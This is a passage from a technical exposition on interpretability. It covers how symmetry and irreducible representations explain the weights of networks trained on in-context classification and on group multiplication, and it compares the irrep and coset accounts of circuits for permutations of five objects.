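- All pairs of common tokens are interchangeable. In real text, some associations are far more frequent than others.
- There are no feed-forward layers. Musat and colleagues argue that the result extends to them, but their argument needs the nonlinearity to commute with rotations of the position features, which ReLU does not.

The proof shows only that training stays in the space if it starts there. The two-layer model started from random weights and became more closely aligned with the space as it trained, but this was only observed in these runs.

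### Enforcing the symmetry during training

When training alone does not produce readable weights, we can push it to do so. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) does this for a transformer that learns to classify from examples in its input. Each token holds a vector of $d$ features and a one-hot label of length $K$, except the last token, whose label is missing and must be predicted by the model. Each task assigns a random direction to every class, and a point belongs to the class whose direction matches it best.

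Reordering the features or renaming the classes does not change the task, but ordinary training produced weights with little visible structure. As discussed under hidden actions, a network can compute a symmetric function while each layer uses its own arbitrary coordinates. Lutz and colleagues remove this freedom by drawing new random permutations of the features and of the labels for every layer in every forward pass. The layer permutes its input, applies attention and undoes the permutation. The weights could absorb a fixed permutation, but when the permutations keep changing, the layer can perform well only by treating all features alike and all labels alike.

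The algebra shows what to expect. Features and labels each split into a uniform part and a part that sums to zero. The two uniform parts are copies of the same irrep, so they can mix through a 2 by 2 matrix, and each zero-sum part has one number of its own. A symmetric weight matrix therefore has $4+1+1=6$ free numbers, whatever $d$ and $K$ are. The trained weights became much more regular, and Lutz and colleagues could read off a rule that uses only two of the six in each matrix, a multiple of the identity on features and another on labels. If $X$ holds the features of the labelled examples and $Y$ their labels, each layer computes

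$$S=\mathrm{softmax}(aXX^\top+cYY^\top),\qquad X\to X+a'SX,\qquad Y\to Y+c'SY.$$

The number $a$ sets how much similar features count, and $c$ sets how much matching labels count. Each layer moves every example towards the ones it resembles, which separates the classes, and adds evidence from nearby examples to the unlabelled point. Many earlier papers had proposed that transformers learn from examples by simulating gradient descent on a classifier, whereas this transformer moves the data points. Lutz and colleagues found the same weight structure after retraining on tasks with noisy labels, with more unlabelled points, and with classes defined by the nearest of several prototypes.

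Reading the symmetrised model is useful only if it works like the original. Lutz and colleagues compared the two on 2,048 tasks, over ten training runs, measuring their predictions, how their output changes when the query point moves slightly, and which examples influence the answer most. On all three measures, a symmetrised and an ordinary model agreed about as well as two ordinary models from different runs. Models given different inputs showed almost no agreement, so the measures reflect something specific to each task. Lutz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of five runs of each kind. Over 10,000 tasks, the probabilities that the two averages gave to the correct class matched with an $R^2$ above 0.98.

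The comparison with a second ordinary model is more informative than the one that averages over runs. Averaging tends to cancel the asymmetries of individual networks, as in the ensembles discussed earlier, so it would bring the two kinds of model closer together anyway. All of these measures concern only inputs and outputs. They make it likely that the ordinary model follows a similar rule, but it could still reach the same answers through different steps inside its layers.

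## Networks that learn to multiply group elements

When a network is trained to multiply elements of a finite group, researchers can list in advance every sector that its weights could use, then measure which ones it does use after training. The network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ and has to output their product $ab$. Examples include addition on a clock face and applying two rearrangements of five objects one after the other.

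Each element enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that element's place and zeros elsewhere, so the input contains no information about how elements multiply. The network trains on a random part of the multiplication table and has to predict the rest. It usually memorises the training pairs quickly and gets the remaining pairs right only much later, which researchers call *grokking*.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes the symmetry of this task. For any group elements $g$ and $h$, replacing $a$ by $ga$ and $b$ by $bh$ changes the answer from $ab$ to $gabh$. The group therefore acts once from the left and once from the right.

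The weights from the input to one neuron form a function of $x$, with one number for each group element $x$. The matrix entries of an irrep, $\rho(x)_{ij}$, are also functions of $x$. The entries of each irrep span one sector, and together the sectors span the whole space of functions. The group Fourier transform writes a function as a combination of these entries, with one matrix of coefficients for each irrep. A real-type irrep of dimension $d$ has a sector of dimension $d^2$. Jeong and colleagues prove that the only subspaces invariant under both actions are sums of complete sectors.

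### Multiplying matrices instead of group elements

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group:

1. The input weights convert $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ of an irrep.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\chi(abc^{-1})$, where $\chi$ is the character of the irrep.

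The last step is linear in the entries of $\rho(ab)$, so the output weights only need to store the entries of $\rho(c^{-1})$. The second step is the hard one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

The score is highest when $c=ab$. Every element $g$ of a finite group has some power equal to the identity, so the eigenvalues of $\rho(g)$ are complex numbers of absolute value 1. Their sum, the character, has real part at most $d$. The real part equals $d$ only if every eigenvalue is 1, which means $\rho(g)=I$. When $c=ab$, the element $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, so the score is $d$. If $\rho$ is *faithful*, meaning that it sends only the identity to $I$, every other answer scores less. A network can also add the scores from several irreps, since each score is highest at the right answer.

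### Addition modulo 5

Take the numbers 0 to 4, with addition that starts again at 0 after 4. Let $\rho(x)$ be the rotation of the plane by $72x$ degrees. For $a=2$ and $b=4$ the matrix product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.81&-0.59\\0.59&-0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.31&0.95\\-0.95&0.31\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.31&-0.95\\0.95&0.31\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the rotation by 72 degrees, which is $\rho(1)$, matching $2+4 \equiv 1 \pmod 5$. The inverse of $c$ is $-c$, so the score of answer $c$ is $2\cos\big(72^\circ(1-c)\big)$. A second irrep rotates by 144 degrees per unit instead of 72.

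| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 72° rotations | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Score from 144° rotations | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Either irrep alone is enough to identify the right answer, by a margin of 1.38. Using both raises the margin to 5, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one under one irrep score badly under the other.

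The entries of these matrices are the sines and cosines of ordinary Fourier analysis. Researchers found these functions in trained networks before connecting them with general groups. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the additions modulo 113. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and most neurons used only one. The matrix from its neurons to its outputs was close to rank 10, with one sine and one cosine direction for each of the five frequencies. Removing these frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

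Nanda and colleagues described the calculation with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb.$$

This is the top-left entry of the matrix product above. Chughtai and colleagues recognised each frequency as an irrep of the cyclic group and the network's scores as sums of characters. The network may need several frequencies because the group is large. With 113 numbers and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores only 0.003 below the right one, out of a maximum of 2.

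The irreps have to come from the group that the task uses. Multiplication modulo a prime $p$ looked harder to interpret than addition, because the weights of trained networks contain all the additive frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform. The nonzero numbers modulo $p$ form a group under multiplication, and the embedding uses only a few frequencies when it is expressed in that group's irreps. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. For $p=5$, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, starting from $2^0$, so multiplying $2=2^1$ by $4=2^2$ means adding the exponents 1 and 2, which gives $2^3=3$.

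### Permutations of five objects

Addition is an easy test, because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter and no irrep is more complicated than a rotation of the plane. Chughtai and colleagues therefore studied the group of 120 permutations of five objects in detail. Its sectors have dimensions 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36, which add up to 120.

The two irreps that matter most here are the *sign* irrep, which has dimension 1, and the *standard* irrep, which has dimension 4. The sign irrep sends a permutation to 1 if we can build it from an even number of swaps, and to $-1$ otherwise. The standard irrep permutes five numbers that sum to zero, like the deviations from the average in earlier examples. Its character is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The table lists both characters for every type of permutation that $abc^{-1}$ can be.

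| Type of permutation | How many | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard irrep is faithful and can solve the task alone, with a margin of 2. The sign irrep cannot, because it gives 60 answers the same top score. But adding it to the standard irrep raises the margin to 3, because it lowers the scores of the ten answers one swap away from the right one, which are the runners-up under the standard irrep.

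The network has a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons without bias terms. It trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 passes, with weight decay. It learned the sign irrep after about 250 passes and the standard irrep after about 50,000. By the end, its scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character, and zero with the other characters. Different characters are orthogonal, so their squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance of the scores.

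### Where the blocks appear

The input weights have rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from the standard sector and 1 from the sign sector. For each of the two inputs, the standard sector contains 93.0 per cent of the weights' squared norm and the sign sector contains 6.95 per cent. With random weights, these shares would be 13.3 and 0.8 per cent.

The neurons also split by irrep, with 119 of the 128 using only the standard irrep, 7 using only the sign irrep, and 2 never activating. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a similar network, with squaring in place of ReLU, ends up with a single irrep.

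We can now write the output weights $U$, a 120 by 128 matrix, in block form. Sort the columns by type of neuron, and use an orthogonal matrix $Q$ to change the 120 outputs to sector coordinates. Then

$$Q^\top U\approx\begin{pmatrix}U_{\text{standard}}&0&0\\0&U_{\text{sign}}&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows come in groups of 16, 1 and 103, and the columns in groups of 119, 7 and 2. The blocks are rectangular because the network has far more standard neurons than the standard sector has dimensions. The standard sector contains 93.4 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' output weights, and the sign sector contains 99.9 per cent for the sign neurons. Only the outputs needed a change of coordinates, because each neuron already belonged to one irrep.

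The standard block contains a simpler matrix. Chughtai and colleagues found the directions in the neurons' activity that hold the 16 entries of $\rho(ab)$. The map from these to the 16 coordinates of the standard sector has one nonzero weight for each entry, and these weights are about equal. Schur's lemma explains this pattern. When the group acts from both sides, the whole 16-dimensional sector is one irrep, so an equivariant map from one copy of it to another has one free parameter.

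The standard neurons also contain the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately. Features made from $\rho(a)$ change when we replace $a$ by $ga$ but not when we replace $b$ by $bh$, whereas every sector of the outputs except the constant changes under both replacements. By the same lemma, an exactly equivariant output matrix must therefore send $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ to zero and can pass on only $\rho(ab)$.

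These blocks are an experimental finding that the gradient argument does not predict, because neither the initial weights nor the random 40 per cent of the table is symmetric.

### Removing parts of the network

Chughtai and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the trained network. For comparison, a network that gives all 120 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
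|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the standard $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons' activity by the exact matrices $\rho(ab)$ | 0.0000007 |
| Keep only the output weights outside the two sectors | 4.80 |
| Remove the standard character from the scores | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the scores | 0.0006 |
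| Remove both characters from the scores | 7.60 |

Removing $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ from the neurons left the loss unchanged, as expected from the symmetry argument. Removing the roughly 6 per cent of output weights that lie outside the two sectors reduced the loss by 12 per cent. The sign irrep's contribution is consistent with the character table. Without this irrep, the network still solves the task, but with a smaller margin and a loss several hundred times as high.

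Jeong and colleagues instead intervened before training. Their networks for the same task took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs. When they confined the input and output weights to the 16-dimensional sector of a four-dimensional irrep, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace never got above 0.8 per cent accuracy. Those confined to half of the sector reached only 23.4 per cent, because each entry of a matrix product depends on a full row of one matrix and a full column of the other. When the network could use only the sign irrep, its accuracy over all pairs could not exceed 1 in 60.

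### How ReLU neurons multiply

For the sign irrep, we can follow the multiplication exactly. Let $s$ and $t$ be the signs of $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or $-1$. Four neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=|s+t|-|s-t|=2st.$$

The output weights supply the plus and minus signs. In the trained network, four of the seven sign neurons each compute one of the first two terms, and the other three each compute one of the last two. With suitable output biases, two neurons are enough, because $st=1-|s-t|$. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained on permutations. However, they explain the rest of the network using subsets of permutations called cosets, not matrices.

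A single sign neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)=\tfrac12(1+s+t+st).$$

Apart from the constant, a sign neuron's activation contains $s$, $t$ and $st$ in equal amounts. Chughtai and colleagues measured the same proportions, finding that $\rho(a)$, $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(ab)$ each explain 33.3 per cent of the variance of the sign neurons. The unwanted $s$ and $t$ terms cancel when the outputs combine several neurons.

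In the standard neurons, $\rho(a)$ explains 39.6 per cent of the variance, $\rho(b)$ 37.1 per cent and $\rho(ab)$ only 11.3 per cent. The network's answers depend on $\rho(ab)$, the smallest of these parts, so a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. After a change of coordinates, Chughtai and colleagues could read the 4 by 4 matrices $\rho(ab)$ off the neurons with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$.

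The remaining 12 per cent of the variance fits none of the three terms. Removing it does not affect performance, and Chughtai and colleagues suspect that it is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer. This is plausible because ReLU can mix sectors. Even products of two standard features, the simplest nonlinear combinations, span four sectors, with irreps of dimension 1, 4, 5 and 6.

A larger gap is that Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how ReLU multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices. They show that $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ go into the neurons and that $\rho(ab)$ comes out. A squaring activation could multiply numbers through the identity $xy=\tfrac14\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big)$, but ReLU has no such identity for general numbers. ReLU can multiply numbers from a short fixed list, such as $-1$, 0 and 1. Chughtai and colleagues give constructions for this as illustrations, but did not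 find them in the standard neurons.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later worked out how the neurons of one irrep combine. They turned their explanation into a program that guarantees a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, even though each neuron in all 100 networks used a single irrep. A network can therefore have block structure even if nobody can yet explain its multiplication step.

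### Other groups and architectures

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using four random seeds for each of two architectures, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) described above and a one-layer transformer. The table gives average losses for the MLPs. "Key terms" are the entries of $\rho(ab)$ for the irreps that a network uses, and the last column refers to training pairs.

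| Group | Elements | Whole network | Only key terms kept | Key terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | 0.000016 | 0.0069 | 5.95 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 118 | 0.000005 | 0.0036 | 8.72 |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 118 | 0.000006 | 0.000002 | 12.4 |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 122 | 0.000018 | 0.000002 | 12.0 |
| Permutations of 5 objects | 120 | 0.000010 | 0.0000002 | 11.7 |
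| Permutations of 6 objects | 720 | 0.000050 | 0.000003 | 12.2 |
| Even permutations of 5 objects | 60 | 0.000019 | 0.0000005 | 9.82 |

In all seven cases, removing the key terms made the network worse than guessing. The sectors of the key irreps contained at least 99 per cent of the MLPs' input weights and 93 per cent of their output weights. For the transformers, the averages for each group were at least 94 and 97 per cent, respectively.

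The evidence that the algorithm is the whole computation is weaker for addition. Keeping only the key terms improved the MLPs for the other five groups but raised the loss several hundredfold for addition. In one transformer trained on addition modulo 118, the loss rose from 0.00000016 to 1.01, so that network also relied on something else in its neurons. Yet characters explained over 92 per cent of the variance of the scores in every addition network, and between 25 and 85 per cent in the others. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the low values to leftover terms from the ReLU step. The two measures rank the groups in opposite orders, so neither is a reliable test alone.

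A network that multiplies a longer list of elements needs a mixing matrix, which maps hidden features to hidden features and whose blocks are square. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which read one element at a time and update a running result. Their activation function is squaring, which makes multiplication easy. When the group consisted of pairs of numbers with modular addition, the networks learned one irrep after another, and their mixing matrix became approximately block-diagonal, with one block for each irrep. A network can use such a matrix to multiply a list of any length with the same number of neurons, because at each step it only has to multiply the running result by the next element.

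### Different seeds, different irreps

Chughtai and colleagues chose this task to find out whether networks trained in similar ways learn the same things. They distinguish *strong universality*, where every such network learns the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, where the networks share underlying principles but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

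Their results support the weak version and contradict the strong one. They trained 50 MLPs on the permutations of five objects, changing only the random seed. The sign and standard irreps were the most common. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some used more. On another seed, the network first generalised with one set of irreps, then added a five-dimensional irrep around pass 100,000 and improved again.

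For addition modulo 113, the four MLPs each used 10 to 15 frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all four. The four transformers each used only three or four, despite having more parameters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites results in which MLPs learned every available frequency and changes to the training settings produced different circuits.

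The choice of frequency is arbitrary in modular addition. Multiplying all the numbers modulo 113 by the same nonzero number relabels the elements without changing the addition table, and a suitable multiplier turns any frequency into any other. Random initial weights don't favour any frequency either. For permutations of five objects, no relabelling that preserves the multiplication table turns one irrep into another, so the irreps can differ in how easily a network learns them.

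Irreps of the same dimension can differ in how easily networks learn them. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign gives the other four-dimensional irrep, which Chughtai and colleagues call *standard-sign*. Its character is 4 at the identity and at most 1 elsewhere, a margin of 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. The MLPs learned standard-sign less often, even though its larger margin would seem to favour it. Wu and colleagues attribute the preference for the standard irrep to the number of neurons required. In their account, a circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair from a set of vectors that the irrep permutes among themselves. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for standard-sign, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. Ranking the irreps by the size of this set gives the order in which the 50 networks favoured them. Adding the sign irrep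 to the standard irrep also raises the margin to 3 with only a few more neurons.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still describes the selection of irreps as something researchers discover only after training. Jeong and colleagues narrow down the candidates before training by looking for the smallest complete sectors that belong to a faithful irrep. For five objects, these are standard and standard-sign, with 16 dimensions each. In 20 runs on the same training pairs, the same sector won every time, even when the other had a slight lead in the initial weights. The winning sector held a median of 90.5 per cent of the squared size of the final input weights. In eight of the runs the share was only 33 to 57 per cent, but those networks still generalised fully.

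A small change to the initial weights can change which irrep wins. Random input weights have about 13.3 per cent of their squared size in each of the two sectors. When Jeong and colleagues raised the losing irrep's share to 15 per cent before training, it won three out of ten runs, and at 18 per cent it won all five runs. They do not know why the other irrep wins without this change.

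## Irreducible representations or cosets

Networks that multiply permutations of five objects have almost all their weights in the standard and sign sectors. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks multiply irrep matrices. Stander and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same task and also found weights concentrated on particular irreps, but concluded that the networks multiply no matrices except the signs. In their account, each neuron detects whether the product belongs to a certain subset of permutations, and the network outputs the one answer consistent with every neuron's result. The disagreement is a good test of how much we can infer from a block pattern.

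### Subgroups and cosets

A *subgroup* is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup $H$. For any group element $g$, the *left coset* $gH$ contains all products $gh$ with $h$ in $H$, and the *right coset* $Hg$ contains all products $hg$. The left cosets divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets.

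Let $a(i)$ be the place where a permutation $a$ moves the object in place $i$, and let $ab$ mean "first $b$, then $a$". Each left coset of $H$ then contains the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to one particular place, and each right coset contains the 24 that move the object in one particular place to place 1.

The even permutations also form a subgroup, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. The cosets of $a$ and $b$ determine the coset of $ab$. For example, an odd permutation times an even one is odd. This holds for every *normal* subgroup, meaning one whose left and right cosets are the same sets. It fails for $H$, which is not normal. If $b$ moves object 1 to place 2, the object's final position depends on what $a$ does to place 2, but the left coset of $a$ determines only what $a$ does to place 1.

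### Multiplying permutations by comparing places

The coset circuit avoids this problem by using left cosets for $b$ and right cosets for $a$. Suppose a neuron must detect whether $ab$ moves object $i$ to place $j$. The permutation $b$ moves the object to place $b(i)$, and $a$ moves the object in place $a^{-1}(j)$ to place $j$. So $ab$ moves object $i$ to place $j$ exactly when $b(i) = a^{-1}(j)$.

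In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron assigns the numbers $v=(4,2,0,-2,-4)$ to the five places and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{a^{-1}(j)}-v_{b(i)}\big).$$

The result is zero if the places match. It is also zero for half of the mismatches, which a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect. When either neuron is active, $ab$ does not move $i$ to $j$, so the output weights lower the scores of the 24 answers that do.

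There are 25 checks, one for each object and place. The simplest version uses one neuron per check and subtracts its activity from those 24 scores. An answer $c$ then scores

$$s(c)=-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{a^{-1}(c(i))}-v_{b(i)}\big).$$

Every term is zero for the right answer, while at least one difference is nonzero for a wrong answer. The five differences always add up to zero, because $a^{-1}(c(i))$ and $b(i)$ each run through all five places once. A wrong answer therefore has at least one positive difference and scores below zero, so the second neuron for each check is unnecessary and 25 neurons are enough. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both do nothing, the right answer scores 0, the answer that swaps objects 1 and 2 scores $-2$, and the one that swaps objects 1 and 5 scores $-8$.

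### Why sector measurements cannot decide

The indicator of a coset equals 1 on the coset and 0 elsewhere. The permutations that send $i$ to $j$ form a coset, and its indicator is one entry of the 5 by 5 permutation matrix. These matrices form a group representation that splits into the trivial irrep, in which every permutation acts as the identity, and the standard irrep. Each of the 25 indicators therefore lies entirely in the trivial and standard sectors, with one fifth of its squared norm in the trivial sector and four fifths in the standard sector.

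If a neuron's values on the cosets average to zero, as 4, 2, 0, $-2$ and $-4$ do, the trivial part is zero and the neuron's input weights lie entirely in the standard sector. A network that compares places would therefore have its weights in the same sector as one that multiplies standard matrices.

The other evidence for matrix multiplication is also ambiguous. Stander and colleagues show that scores can correlate with a character because the network counts cosets. The permutations $ab$ and $c$ share one of the 25 cosets for each object that they move to the same place. The number of shared cosets is therefore the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is the standard character plus 1. The score $s(c)$ is not exactly this count, because some mismatches lower it more than others. For the evenly spaced $v$, its correlation with the standard character is 0.73. Chughtai and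 colleagues measured 0.767 in a network that also had sign neurons.

They read the matrices $\rho(ab)$ off the neurons, but that doesn't show whether the network uses irreducible representations or cosets either, because the 25 checks correspond to the entries of the permutation matrix of $ab$, and every entry of the standard matrix $\rho(ab)$ is a linear combination of those entries.

We can also calculate what share of a coset neuron's variance each of these matrices should explain. For random inputs, the two places the neuron compares are independent, so there are only 25 equally likely cases.

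| Part of the neuron's activity | Coset neuron with even spacing | Measured in standard neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho(a)$ | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| $\rho(b)$ | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| $\rho(ab)$ | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| None of these | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The measured values come from Chughtai and colleagues, who could not explain the last row. In a coset neuron, this part arises because the activity depends on whether two places match and, if they don't, on how far apart $v$ puts them. The close agreement depends on how $v$ spaces the places. If $v$ gave one place a different value from the other four, $\rho(ab)$ would explain only 4.8 per cent.

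### Looking inside a sector

A typical function in the standard sector takes a different value on each of the 120 permutations, whereas a coset neuron's input weights from $a$ take only five values. This difference is visible in the weights, and Stander and colleagues measured it. For a function $f$ and a subgroup $H$, they add up the variance of $f$ within each coset and divide by its total variance:

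$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big(f|_{gH}\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

A function that is constant on every coset scores 0, and a function unrelated to a large subgroup scores roughly the number of cosets. For one neuron and a subgroup with six cosets, the score fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below $10^{-5}$ at step 130,000.

They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, then searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron. Over 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below $10^{-6}$. The matrix account does not predict this, because it does not restrict which combinations of an irrep's entries a neuron uses.

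Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, but this is a weak test because so few neurons scored that high. With a cut-off of $10^{-7}$, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, although many other networks failed.

Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it intact. Wu and colleagues later repeated these interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. The cosets of a subgroup split the group into equal parts, so the size of the subgroup must divide the size of the group. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, and a network can't use a coset circuit there.

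| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns, so these interventions are at best weak evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues emphasized the absolute-value intervention, which cut the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $(x+|x|)/2$, and the $x$ terms cancel when we add up the neurons, just as the five differences did above. Replacing ReLU with $|x|$ therefore doubles the scores, which reduces the loss in any network that already answers correctly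 and whose $x$ terms cancel.

### One circuit that fits both descriptions

Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of irrep entries the neurons use, and described circuits built from sets of vectors that an irrep permutes among themselves. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, these vectors pointed to the corners of a tetrahedron, and for the even permutations of five objects they pointed to the corners of an icosahedron. The standard irrep for permutations of five objects permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

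Each ordered pair $(u,u')$ from such a set has at least one neuron, and all neurons in a circuit share a further vector $v$. Up to scaling, a neuron has

$$\text{input weights } u^\top\rho(a)v \text{ and } -v^\top\rho(b)u',\qquad \text{output weights } -u^\top\rho(c)u'.$$

These weights fit both earlier descriptions of single neurons. They are combinations of the entries of one irrep, so they lie in one sector. They are also constant on cosets, because the group elements that leave $u$ unchanged form a subgroup, and all elements of one left coset of that subgroup send $u$ to the same vector. Wu and colleagues also prove a converse, that any function that lies in one sector and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can be written as $w^\top\rho(g)u$, where $u$ belongs to such a set of vectors.

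For the standard irrep, we can check that this is the coset circuit described above. Label the five vectors $u_1,\dots,u_5$ by place, and let the entries of $v$ be the numbers assigned to the places. Then

$$u_j^\top\rho(a)v=v_{a^{-1}(j)},\qquad v^\top\rho(b)u_i=v_{b(i)},$$

and $u_j^\top\rho(c)u_i$ equals $4/5$ if $c$ moves $i$ to $j$ and $-1/5$ otherwise. Adding up the 25 neurons gives $s(c)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The coset circuit and the irrep circuit are therefore the same circuit.

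No neuron in this circuit multiplies matrices. It receives one number from $\rho(a)$ and one from $\rho(b)$, adds them and applies ReLU. The group product appears only in the sum over neurons. If we number the objects by where $b$ puts them, the score becomes

$$s(c)=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\pi(k)}-v_k\big),\qquad \pi=a^{-1}cb^{-1}.$$

It depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$ only through $\pi$, which is the identity exactly when $c=ab$. So the circuit respects the group's action from the left and from the right, although the architecture does not require this.

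Sector measurements show that trained neurons use one irrep each even when they match subgroups whose indicators use several nontrivial sectors. The coset account alone leaves this out. Apart from the whole group and the identity, the permutations of five objects have 17 kinds of subgroup, and according to Stander and colleagues, only three have an indicator that uses a single nontrivial sector. For the 12 even permutations that fix one object, the indicator minus its mean has about 44 per cent of its squared norm in the standard sector, 44 per cent in the standard-sign sector and 11 per cent in the sign sector. Neurons that match such subgroups use one irrep each because their values on the cosets make the other parts cancel. Stander and colleagues have no explanation for this.

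### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues used their accuracy guarantees to compare the explanations. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a good explanation should give a similar guarantee with less computation. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
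2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.
3. It bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, since the idealised network then differs more from the real one and the bound gets worse.

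Because of the circuit's symmetry, the idealised scores depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs and the program calculates it only once. For $m$ neurons and a group of $n$ elements, brute force takes about $mn^3$ operations and the proof about $mn^2$. For five objects, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The 0.75 seconds does not include the time needed to find the explanation.

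As mentioned earlier, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The mean over all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because most guarantees were close to either 100 per cent or zero. On inspection, 45 of the networks did not fit the proposed circuit, and Wu and colleagues found two kinds of deviation:

- In some networks, the vector $v$ varied from neuron to neuron. The differences in $s(c)$ then need not add up to zero, and the symmetry argument fails. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled in a poor local minimum.
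- In others, some of the pairs $(u,u')$ had no neuron. These networks may approximate the full sum with fewer terms, as networks for modular addition do, but Wu and colleagues have not shown this.

For the 55 networks that fit, the mean guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The circuit is less successful on other groups, failing to fit 48 per cent of networks for permutations of four objects and 78 per cent of those for even permutations of five. Yet the neurons in all 100 main networks were both constant on cosets and limited to one irrep, so the explanation can fail even when both patterns are present.

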